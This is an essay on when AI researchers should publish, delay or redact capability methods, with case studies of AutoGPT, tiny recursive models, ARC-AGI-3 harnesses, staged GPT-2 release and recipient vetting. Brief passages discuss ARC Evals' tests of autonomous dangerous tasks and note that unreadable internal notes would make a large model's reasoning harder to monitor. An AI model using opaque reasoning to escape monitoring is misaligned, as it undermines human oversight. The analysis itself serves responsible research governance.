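A safety test inspired AutoGPT. ARC Evals, then the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR, had built a scaffold around GPT-4 to test whether the model could carry out dangerous tasks on its own. OpenAI described the tests in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote AutoGPT, read the description and later told the team in writing that it had inspired him.

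He apparently needed no code or technical details from the team. He learned from the description that people were putting GPT-4 in charge of multi-step tasks, and he could work out a loop himself. Enthusiasts took up his program within weeks. Publishing the results while withholding the code would have made no difference here.

ARC Evals thinks something like AutoGPT would probably have appeared soon anyway. One reason is that other developers had independently created LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, before the team published anything. The team still took the episode seriously enough to redact a later report. Its staff leaned towards publishing more, but some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns.

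No one seems to have measured what AutoGPT added to GPT-4, and it may have been very little. Christiano noted that both AutoGPT and LangChain became popular before they worked well. AutoGPT also ran on one of the largest models from the start, so there was no later transfer to large models to observe. Better scaffolds have since helped strong models such as GPT-5, but that doesn't show that AutoGPT, or the description that inspired it, contributed to those scaffolds.

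### Small recursive models

In 2025 several very small models did surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a brain-inspired model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples. It uses two small networks, one of which updates its state more slowly than the other. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) then replaced the two networks with one. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has two layers and 7 million parameters.

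TRM starts with a puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a set of private notes, all encoded as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to improve the answer. If each round had six updates to the notes and one to the answer, 16 rounds would take 112 passes through the same small network.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
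| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | not given |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3, medium effort | undisclosed | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The HRM score comes from *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), and the scores of the two OpenAI models come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% on those puzzles as noise, so TRM was doing something that leading language models of early 2025 could not. The comparison favors TRM in one way, because TRM was specialized for this type of puzzle and the language models were general-purpose.

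Later researchers removed parts of the design to see what mattered. The two-speed hierarchy that gave HRM its name seems to have mattered least. TRM does without two separate networks and still scores higher. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) mentions analyses suggesting that most of HRM's gains came from recurrence, which means running the same layers repeatedly. This matters when judging a leak, because the description of a method may credit the wrong part. A company would have gained little by copying HRM's hierarchy, but could have learned what to copy from the later analyses.

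Models with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each round runs the layers many times. For ARC puzzles, researchers usually also turn or recolour each puzzle in many ways, have the model solve every version, convert the answers back and choose the most common grid. The small models make up for having fewer parameters and less training data by using more computation when they run, much as in the experiments by Snell and colleagues.

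The inventors disclosed these methods in full. TRM also won first prize for papers in a public contest, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so every large developer could have heard of it. But the reported gains from HRM and TRM come from models with millions of parameters on narrow puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC. There is no known published result in which their recipe improves one of the largest general-purpose models.

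GPT-6 Astra may also run its layers repeatedly, if the press reports about looped transformers are right. But recurrence is much older than HRM, so this wouldn't show that OpenAI learned anything from the small models.

TRM lets people solve some puzzles without a large black box, but its notes are numbers that people can't read. If the method did carry over to large models, sharing it would have been unfortunate, because it would make their reasoning harder to monitor.

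### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the single puzzles with interactive environments in which a system must work out what to do over many steps. People can solve all of them. A model takes the test through a harness, software that shows it what is happening and passes its actions back. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

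The lower score came from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A long run produces more information than a model can usefully keep in view, so some of it has to be shortened or dropped. Both scores are from the same day and the same model, so the difference doesn't show that Astra improved.

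The 37-point gap is larger than the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in July. It is the most direct evidence so far that a scaffold can still greatly improve one of the largest models. The full effect is unknown because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for further improvement.

An outsider's scaffold might not help Astra as much, because OpenAI designed these features for its own models and may have trained Astra to work with them. ARC Prize also didn't report what the same features do for a small model, so we can't calculate a carry-over. The main lesson for the invented group is that it can't assume its pipeline is harmless to publish just because the largest models already plan their own work well.

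### Methods that left no trace

All of these methods are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Few people publish a paper to report that a trick for small models did nothing for a large one. Suppose researchers publish 100 methods for small models and 20 of them carry over well to large ones. If people write about half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures, readers will hear of ten successes and four failures, and will think that 71% of methods carry over when the true figure is 20%. This bias could easily make the dilemma look much more common than it is.

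A company that tries a published method on its largest model has strong reason to keep a good result secret and little reason to report a failure. The lack of any public result for recursive models at large scale could therefore mean that nobody has tried them, that they failed, or that they worked.

The hardest thing to learn from these cases is whether publication made any difference. Only in the cases of AutoGPT, H3 and Hyena did the people who used the earlier work say it had influenced them, and none of them was training one of the largest models. Their statements show only where the idea came from. Richards can truthfully say that the system card inspired him, but no one knows what he, or one of the people already building similar tools, would have written that spring without it.

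## Estimating what publication would change

Suppose tests suggest that the invented group's bug-fixing method would be worth a 32-fold increase in training compute to a company with one of the largest models. Publishing it may still change nothing, because the company may have been using it for a year. The counterfactual effect of publication is the difference between what happens if the group publishes and what would have happened anyway. To estimate it, the group needs to answer four questions:

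1. How soon would others find the method?
2. Do the largest developers already have it?
3. Who could use it?
4. How much safety work would it make possible?

The first two answers limit how much publication can speed up any one developer. If ordinary progress cuts compute requirements eightfold a year, a 32-fold gain equals 20 months of progress. But if the developer would have found the method itself in eight months, publication can bring its future models forward by eight months at most, because after that it would have had the method anyway. The limit is the shorter of these two periods. It leaves out follow-up research, which would also start earlier.

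### How soon others would find it

Most ideas seem to have few independent discoverers. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) collects several attempts to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) uses a database to which biologists submit protein structures before publishing them, so when two teams work on the same protein, the database records both. By Clancy's account, this happened for 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patents.

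If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being rediscovered and published, the chance that this happens within 20 years is only 33–46%. The Cold War offers some evidence that such long delays happen. American and Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart, and a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

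These averages probably don't apply to a valuable AI method. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) go further in *Is Science Inevitable?*, arguing that breakthroughs usually have several discoverers. They studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had drawn citations away from the work they built on, and treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries. By this measure, Turing and Church made the same breakthrough when each reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. The measure is indirect, because two papers can displace the same work with quite different ideas. It also doesn't show how long a second discovery takes.

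AI researchers have often made the same discovery at nearly the same time, as they did with chain of thought. Many companies are now looking for better ways to organise small models, so a year or so seems a better guess for how long others would take to find the invented pipeline than the 40 years implied by a rate of 2.5% a year.

Even without rediscovery, a method loses its value when something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, combine both effects in what they call an insight's shelf life. They say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If the chances of rediscovery and replacement each stay constant over time, the average shelf life is

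1 / (1/R + 1/S)

where R is the average wait for rediscovery and S the average wait for a replacement. Suppose something better comes along after two years on average. With R at 40 years, secrecy keeps something useful from other developers for about 23 months, and with R at one year it does so for eight months. A very low rate of rediscovery therefore doesn't mean that secrecy buys decades.

### Research with AI assistance

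AI systems that help with research may shorten this delay. If they doubled the speed of all AI research, rediscovery and replacement would each take half as long, and the eight months would shrink to four. Secrecy would still hold back the same amount of progress, because the field would do eight months' work in four. But governments and safety researchers would gain only four months, and would get less done in that time unless their work sped up too.

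AI could also make rediscovery more likely by leading many people to the same ideas. *PROBE* (2026) compares the software bugs that AI agents find with those on a list compiled from human findings. For the median type of bug, separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with each other 6.3 times as much as with the human list. A different model had an 87% chance of finding a bug on the list if all nine Luna runs had found it, and a 5% chance if none had.

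These results may not apply to training methods, because an agent can find a bug by reading code, whereas someone has to use compute to learn whether a training method works. Still, they suggest that the effect of publishing depends on where the invented group got its idea. If a commercial model proposed dividing the work into four tasks, other people who ask that model will probably get the same suggestion, but if an engineer thought of it while working on something else, AI agents may continue to miss it.

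The group can test this with little effort. It can describe the problem, without the method, to several open-weight models on its own machines, ask each for 50 solutions and count how often the method comes up. If it comes up in a third of the answers, keeping it secret won't achieve much.

AI may also make it easier to work out a secret from a finished product. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* quotes someone wondering how long it will be before AI can work out Coca-Cola's recipe from the ingredients on the can, but this is speculation about trade secrets in general. There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly AI systems rediscover unpublished training methods, so the group can say only that the delay before rediscovery is probably getting shorter.

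### What the largest developers already know

The largest developers know things that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck gives two examples. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text before DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI staff wrongly assumed other companies knew the technique, so even insiders can misjudge how widely a method is known.

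Overall, Buck guesses that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This suggests that companies don't have many important secrets, but it doesn't show how far their methods are ahead of published ones. The guess is about information that helps with safety, and Buck considers technical advances the least important part of that information. Buck also hears a lot of industry gossip that a small research group might not.

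Companies have become less willing to publish their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think such advances now spread mainly when employees change companies. The invented group therefore can't look up whether a company has its method, though the company can read the group's paper. The group can get some clues from the company's products. If its coding agent already lists requirements, finds the relevant code and checks its changes in separate steps, the company probably has most of the method.

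Suppose the group thinks there is a 50% chance that a given company already has the method, and that otherwise the company would find it in eight months. In case B, where the method is equivalent to using 32 times the training compute, publication would bring the company's models forward by at most four months on average. In case A, the method is equivalent to only doubling the compute, or about four months of progress, so the average falls to two months. But if one company has the method and four don't, publication gives it to the other four, and the first may speed up to protect its lead.

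### Who could use it

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For the invented pipeline, these might be medium-sized companies with good engineers but no time for research. Hobbyists may be unable to apply the method until someone publishes code, and the largest developers may be able to discover it themselves. But if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, the zone includes almost everyone who can apply it, even at the largest developers.

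Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a training recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Scaffolds and prompting techniques require few resources, so a small team can use them to get more out of a downloaded model. The pipeline consists mostly of methods like these.

The same method can help two developers by very different amounts. Suppose one trains at the 8-billion-parameter scale, with 7.7 × 10²¹ calculations, and another uses 4,096 times as much compute. Each developer's effective compute is the amount it would need to do equally well without the method, which equals its actual compute times the method's multiplier at that scale. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of the smaller developer's actual compute.

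| | Small developer | Large developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| After publication, case A | 8 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| After publication, case B | 8 | 131,072 | 16,384 |

Both developers gain in absolute terms in both cases. The gap between them narrows in case A, because the method helps the small developer more, and widens in case B.

At eightfold progress a year, these ratios can be converted into time. Without the method, and with fixed budgets, the small developer would reach the large one's present level in four years. In case A, the method lets the large developer reach each new level four months sooner and the small one a year sooner, so the gap shrinks to three years and four months. In case B, the large developer reaches each level 20 months sooner and the small one still a year sooner, so the gap grows to four years and eight months. These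 figures are the most extreme because they assume that nobody else would ever have found the method.

Whether publication looks good depends on which danger matters most. If it is the first model that can do something catastrophic, the absolute gain matters, and publication does harm in both cases, though much more in case B. If it is one company getting too far ahead of everyone else, the ratio matters, and case A is a reason to publish. A third danger is having too little time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from the developer that discovers it to people who would misuse it. Case A shortens that period and case B lengthens it, although in case B the ability also appears much sooner.

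The ratio is an incomplete measure for a group that wants readable systems to replace black boxes, because a smaller gap isn't always enough to make a small developer competitive. Pilz and colleagues point out that in high-speed trading, a slight advantage can bring most of the profit. But where performance on a task has a ceiling, publication mostly helps others catch up. For example, once a large model repairs nearly every routine bug, further gains are worth little to its owner.

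The result also changes if the large developer already has the method. Its effective compute is then 8,192 or 131,072 both before and after publication, while the small developer's rises from one to eight. The gap narrows eightfold in both cases, and the largest model doesn't improve.

### Wider access and rules based on compute

Publication can do harm even if it doesn't strengthen the largest models, because it makes existing abilities cheaper and so available to more people. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Published methods explain only part of that drop, because chips also became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for very small models, better algorithms may have contributed less than better hardware over ten years (about 20-fold compared with 32-fold).

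Reducing the compute needed for training also weakens rules that depend on training compute. Suppose a government requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁴ calculations (an invented figure). The single model that matches the invented pipeline takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the rule covers it. The 8-billion-parameter model inside the pipeline took 7.2 × 10²³, so the pipeline is exempt even though it does the same work. This would be a serious gap if the pipeline looked for ways to break into software instead of repairing it.

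The government could lower its threshold eightfold, to about 6 × 10²³, but it would then also have to test many models of modest ability whose developers don't use the method. Ordinary progress has the same effect on the threshold each year, so an eightfold method shortens the rule's useful life by roughly a year. Counting training compute also misses whatever a scaffold adds while the system runs.

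Pilz and colleagues still think that overseeing the developers with the most compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous abilities will usually appear first in those developers' models. Publishing the invented method wouldn't change that, but it would shorten the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the point where developers below the threshold have it too. In case A, where the largest developers gain little, this would be the main harm.

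### Attackers and defenders

Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually publish it after giving the maker time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether AI researchers can rely on the same reasoning. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because a repair often takes only weeks, reaches users automatically and removes the flaw completely. Attackers would also quite often have found the flaw without the publication.

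Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are also hard to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

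Detection can also fail. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they removed the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

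The framework fits the dilemma badly in several ways. It deals with deliberate misuse, but a company that adopts the invented pipeline wants to sell a better product, and may employ many of the people who work on making large models safe. The framework also leaves out the wider benefits of science, which Shevlane and Dafoe say a full decision would have to include. The defensive benefit they have in mind is a remedy for the harm that the research could cause. Knowing how to divide up bug repairs doesn't help anyone control a more powerful black box, and the safety benefit comes from people using the pipeline in place of one.

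An appendix is more relevant because it extends the framework to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals before its risks. The main remedy then is to fix the technology itself, before publication if necessary. A developer can fix a text generator that produces insults, but the invented group probably can't alter its method so that it works on small models and fails on large ones.

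Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging the line of research that a paper belongs to, as well as the paper itself. When OpenAI held back part of GPT-2, critics objected that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but researchers soon began to make it easier to steer. For the pipeline, this means considering what it would become if a large developer trained it end to end.

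Researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five small groups have the method and each expects the other four to publish. Each can conclude that its own paper makes no difference, so all five publish, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did.

This seems to conflict with estimating a counterfactual effect, but the group can largely follow both. Shevlane and Dafoe still consider whether people who might do harm would discover the same thing independently. The group should likewise consider the chance that a large company finds the method and tells nobody, since no agreement among researchers would prevent that. It shouldn't treat the papers it expects from similar groups as permission to publish, especially if it could ask those groups to wait. Once one of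 them has published, the others gain little by holding back.

### The overhang argument

So far, every month by which publication brings more capable AI forward has counted as a harm. In July 2023 Christiano argued that this may be wrong for agents built from language models. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, they would leave many easy improvements unmade, which he called an overhang. Later, when models were more powerful and there was more money to be made, investment would rise and people would make those improvements quickly. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer to make during that dangerous period, so progress in that period would be slower.

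Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a later day was worth about twice as much as an early one, and in many cases much more, because researchers would be able to study dangerous systems directly. If r is the number of days returned and v the value of a later day, then

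net effect = r × v − 1

in early days gained or lost. The last column shows what happens if a later day is worth four times as much.

| Days returned (r) | Net effect with v = 2 | Net effect with v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With his central guesses, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The range he accepted runs from losing a full day to gaining most of one, so the argument doesn't settle whether acceleration is good or bad. He acknowledged that some people believe the opposite, that progress now speeds up later progress. He thought the previous ten years of AI counted against this view but didn't set out the evidence.

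The argument can't hold for every kind of progress. Speeding up everything by a day brings the future a day closer, so the average return must be zero. Christiano expected neglected areas to return more than that and heavily funded ones less. The argument is therefore weaker for scaffolds in 2026 than in 2023, because developers now invest heavily in them and have already made many of the easy improvements. If publishing the pipeline returned a quarter of a day for each day of acceleration, the net effect would be −0.5 with v = 2. Some of the later days that Christiano wanted to save may also be happening now, so a future day would no longer be worth twice as much as today.

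Christiano tentatively guessed that better agent designs were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged people from working on them as a way to improve safety. He thought such work would achieve very little because other researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

### The safety work that publication would enable

Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes. This information includes test tasks, results, and descriptions of what agents do well and badly. It includes details of an agent's design only where they are hard to separate from the results, so the guess is not a case for publishing new methods.

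His reasons are also much weaker for methods. People who build language models already know fairly well what the models can do, so test results mainly inform outsiders, including policymakers. With a new method, the builders learn the most and can use it immediately, while a government official can do almost nothing with it. The ratio of benefits to harms for the invented pipeline could therefore be far below five, and the group has to estimate it separately.

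The estimate can start with a list of the teams that would use the method and what each would do without it. Suppose 12 safety teams are interested, of which nine already have a system that works about as well and three would take on projects they can't do now. Only those three teams' projects count as safety work that the method makes possible. If another group would have published the method eight months later, publishing now brings those projects forward by at most eight months. The same limit applies to the harm.

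The group should also ask how many users would stop using a large model. If 200 companies try the pipeline and 190 of them put a large commercial model in all four places, publication will have done little to reduce reliance on black boxes. If the three safety teams could get the method directly from the group, publishing it would help them very little.

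## Choosing what to release and to whom

The hypothetical group has a claim about its bug-fixing method, test results, a design, notes on failures, code and model weights. It can release each of these to different people at different times, or keep some of them secret. Most published advice on such choices is about finished models, and some of it works badly for methods.

### What there is to release

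| Item | What a safety researcher can check with it | What a large developer gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the pipeline works | Nothing | A reason to look for the method |
| Test results | Whether the claim is plausible | An estimate of what the method is worth |
| The design | Whether people can follow the steps, and whether a rebuilt pipeline works | Nearly everything |
| Failure notes | Where the system breaks, and what it does without its limits | Fewer failed experiments |
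| Code | Whether it calls a hidden large model, and whether the tests give the same results again | A few weeks of programming |
| Weights | How the finished system behaves on new tasks | Very little |

The weights are usually the most dangerous part of a finished model, but with these methods the design matters most, because a large developer's engineers could write the code themselves from a clear description. Publishing a paper but withholding the weights, a common compromise, would still give away the method.

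Announcing a result can do harm even if the method is withheld. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that draws attention to a risky idea. AutoGPT's author needed only a short description of someone else's tests to get the idea for it. If the group announces that small models can match one trained with eight times the compute, large developers learn that the method is worth looking for, and if it adds that the gain comes from dividing up the work, they also learn where to look.

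Notes on failures help both safety researchers and developers of the largest models. Suppose the checking model approved almost everything once the group had trained it alongside the third model. Publishing that result would warn safety researchers of the danger, and it would save developers the month the group spent finding it.

The group could help safety researchers without revealing the design by publishing its test bugs and its experiments on whether written notes guide the repairs. People could use both to examine any legible system.

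Items released separately can reveal more together than they do alone. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a similar problem with research, where pieces that look innocent on their own may enable serious misuse when combined. A table of a system's scores with each part removed, plus a remark about what "the second model" gets wrong, might let an engineer work out how the group divided the task. Before the group releases anything, someone should read it alongside the group's earlier papers and talks.

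### Publishing later or in stages

Full publication brings the most scrutiny, lets small developers use the method and gives its inventors the credit. But Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publication is irreversible, while a group that withholds something can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when the group is very unsure. Waiting also causes permanent losses, though, because a safety project that starts eight months late can't recover that time.

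A group that delays release can set a fixed date, reassess the risk every two months or so, or wait for an event such as someone else's paper. It can also release a system in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or produce abusive posts. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside research organisations studied how easily the model's text fooled people, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was and how well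 software could detect its writing.

OpenAI's staff found some discussion of misuse but little sign that anyone was acting on it, though they acknowledged that they might not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Outsiders were also reproducing the model. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, replicated it and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

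A leak can also end a delay early. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

The hypothetical group can't stage its release by model size, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because one description of the method works for models of every size. It could instead release its tests first, then its results, the design and finally the code. Each stage is useful only if the group can learn something during it that might change the next decision. OpenAI could look for misuse in public forums, but a company that adopts the group's method has no reason to mention it there. The group should therefore tie each stage to something it can observe, such as the result of swapping a component or a new product that divides the work in the same way.

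Wasil and colleagues propose a way for researchers to delay publication while protecting their credit for a finding. The researchers write their paper, give it a trusted timestamp and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they are withholding it. If another team publishes much the same finding, the researchers release their paper and the statement. If nobody publishes it within a set time, they may release the paper anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first.

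This suits the dilemma well, because releasing the group's paper makes the least difference once someone else has published the method. The two teams may still have to share the credit, and someone has to judge whether the findings are similar enough. A large company might also find the method and publish nothing, in which case the paper would stay unpublished without holding that company back. The group therefore needs a deadline for deciding. The estimates in the previous section suggest that secrecy would keep the pipeline's method useful for about eight months on average, so a year is a generous limit.

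### Leaving parts out

Biologists have more experience removing dangerous details from papers. In 2012 researchers discovered a new strain of botulinum, a highly lethal nerve toxin. According to Wasil and colleagues, the researchers left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with other scientists so that work on an antitoxin could start quickly. This worked well because the sequence was hard to guess and the people who needed it were easy to identify.

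In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that researchers remove important methods from a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading H5N1 researchers then paused such work for about a year, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) reports that the board reversed this recommendation after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

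Redacting the pipeline works only if the missing part is hard to guess. If most of the gain comes from 3,000 carefully chosen training examples, the group can describe the design and withhold the examples. If it comes from dividing the work into four tasks, the group has to leave out the division, and little of the paper remains. The ablations from the carry-over test can show which part produces most of the gain.

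Withholding only the code does more to stop unskilled users than it does to stop large developers. The inventors of Face2Face, a program that changes people's expressions in videos in real time, didn't share their code, and Ovadya and Whittlestone report that nobody had made an easy-to-use product from it in three years. A company with hundreds of engineers would have much less trouble writing its own code from a published method.

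When a good paper poses a significant risk, Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes companies and research groups, recommends redacting it, releasing it in stages or sharing its code only with vetted people. It also asks researchers to report their work's contribution, its purpose, the harm it might do and how much compute they used. The compute figure helps others repeat an experiment and judge who has the resources to copy it. A large developer would also learn from the pipeline's figure how much compute the method could save. The researchers behind the pipeline could report the compute they used and leave out the comparison with a single model, though a developer could probably make that comparison from the test scores.

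The same recommendations warn reviewers not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors list, because authors would learn to hide the serious ones. A reviewer of the pipeline should therefore estimate the carry-over independently, even if the group has already supplied an estimate.

### ARC Evals' redactions

The evaluation team ARC Evals faced a similar decision in August 2023, when it published a report on tests of how well language-model agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. The team withheld significant material, including complete transcripts of the agents' runs and more detailed accounts of what they did well and badly. Researchers working on safety evaluations could ask for additional access, and the team also planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers.

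Its best guess was that a fuller report would reduce risk overall and do relatively little to advance dangerous abilities. It cited Christiano's case for sharing such information, but held that view less confidently than he did, and its staff disagreed among themselves. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved of a fuller report.

When several groups have the same method, one group that publishes it decides for all of them. Suppose five groups have a dangerous method, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is harmless and publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each group should therefore ask what the others think before it publishes.

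Some readers of a draft of the ARC Evals report had significant concerns about a fuller version. There was no consensus, little public discussion and only an early analysis, so the team chose caution for the time being. It published its reasons and asked for comments.

Withholding material that is probably safe can be reasonable if waiting does little harm. Here, waiting mainly hurt people who wanted to check the results, because they would have learned the most from the transcripts. The team said it might release the material once the risk was clearly minimal, or once further analysis made it confident enough, but it set no date for deciding.

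Its choice of recipients also suits evaluations better than methods. An AI company needs to know what its own model can do, so sharing test results with it makes sense. But if the invented group shared its design with the same companies, it would be giving the method to the developers it least wanted to have it.

### Testing the system without sharing the method

The group can also let people use the pipeline without showing them how it works. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this approach, in which outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive its answers but never get a copy of the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way, so it could set rules, monitor use and cut off anyone who broke them. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests going further by letting researchers submit programs that study a model's inner workings and receive only the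 results.

A reviewer could test the pipeline by sending the group 300 bugs it has never seen and scoring the repairs. The reviewer could also send a program that reads the pipeline's logs on the group's computers and reports only how many requests went to each model. These tests could confirm that the pipeline works and doesn't secretly depend on a large model.

Structured access doesn't let outsiders confirm that the pipeline is legible, because a reviewer would have to read its messages, which reveal the design. The group could let a reviewer read them in its office without making copies, but the reviewer would still leave knowing how to build a pipeline. The group can't withdraw that knowledge the way a developer can withdraw access to a model. Structured access is therefore a good way to check performance, but checking legibility requires people the group can trust.

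### Vetting the recipients

Ovadya and Whittlestone report that researchers who share risky models often vet applicants with little more than an improvised, error-prone Google search. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-2. It negotiated at length with each partner, then signed a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use, let the partner generate text through a secure interface, or did both. This was slow, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once, then giving them access to several models on the same terms, much as some genetics researchers share data.

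For a method, the group should ask four things about each recipient:

1. **Need.** What will the person do with the material, and would something less revealing be enough? Someone repeating the experiments needs the design and the code, while a policy researcher may need only the results.
2. **Employer and conflicts of interest.** Does the person work for, advise or own shares in a company that trains the largest models? Does an employment contract give the company rights to what the person learns? Partnership on AI notes that many academics also hold posts at technology companies, so a university address doesn't answer these questions.
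3. **Ability to keep a confidence.** Where will the person store the files, and who else can read them? Someone who pastes the design into a commercial AI model to get a summary has sent it to the model's owner.
4. **Passing it on.** Whom may the recipient tell? Computer security teams often label information with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means that the recipient may tell nobody, amber only people who need to know, green closely trusted people, and white anyone. The group could label its design amber and its test results green.

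A safety researcher at a large AI company is the hardest case. The researcher may be honest, have an excellent project and need the method more than anyone outside the company. But the reasons that justify using the method on the company's models also justify showing it to colleagues. The group could offer the researcher its results and tests, and share the design only if the group is willing to let the whole company have it.

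Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, so there should be a reason to include them. If each of n people independently keeps the secret with probability p, the chance of a leak is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.995, it is 39% for 100 people and 92% for 500. Wasil and colleagues, who use this example, give 60% for 100 people, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks. For 14 people, the chance of a leak is 7%, or 25% if p is 0.98. These probabilities are invented, and recipients who share an office or a computer system aren't independent.

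The group also has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer recipients who are likely to praise the work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they report something unflattering. A small group could ask a university or a funder to make that choice. At the least, the group should promise in writing that recipients can report bad results without losing access.

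There is no common standard for deciding what to release and to whom, even for models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. There also seems to be no agreed practice for sharing safety methods with restrictions, so a careful group has to write its own terms.

### The case against withholding

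Publishing nothing prevents most leaks and takes the group almost no effort, but it has large drawbacks for everyone else, including that nobody outside can replicate the work. Outside researchers could work out which parts of the small model HRM mattered because its inventors had disclosed the whole design. Suppose each outside reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw in the pipeline. The chance that at least one reader finds it is then 49% with three vetted readers and 99.9% with 30 readers.

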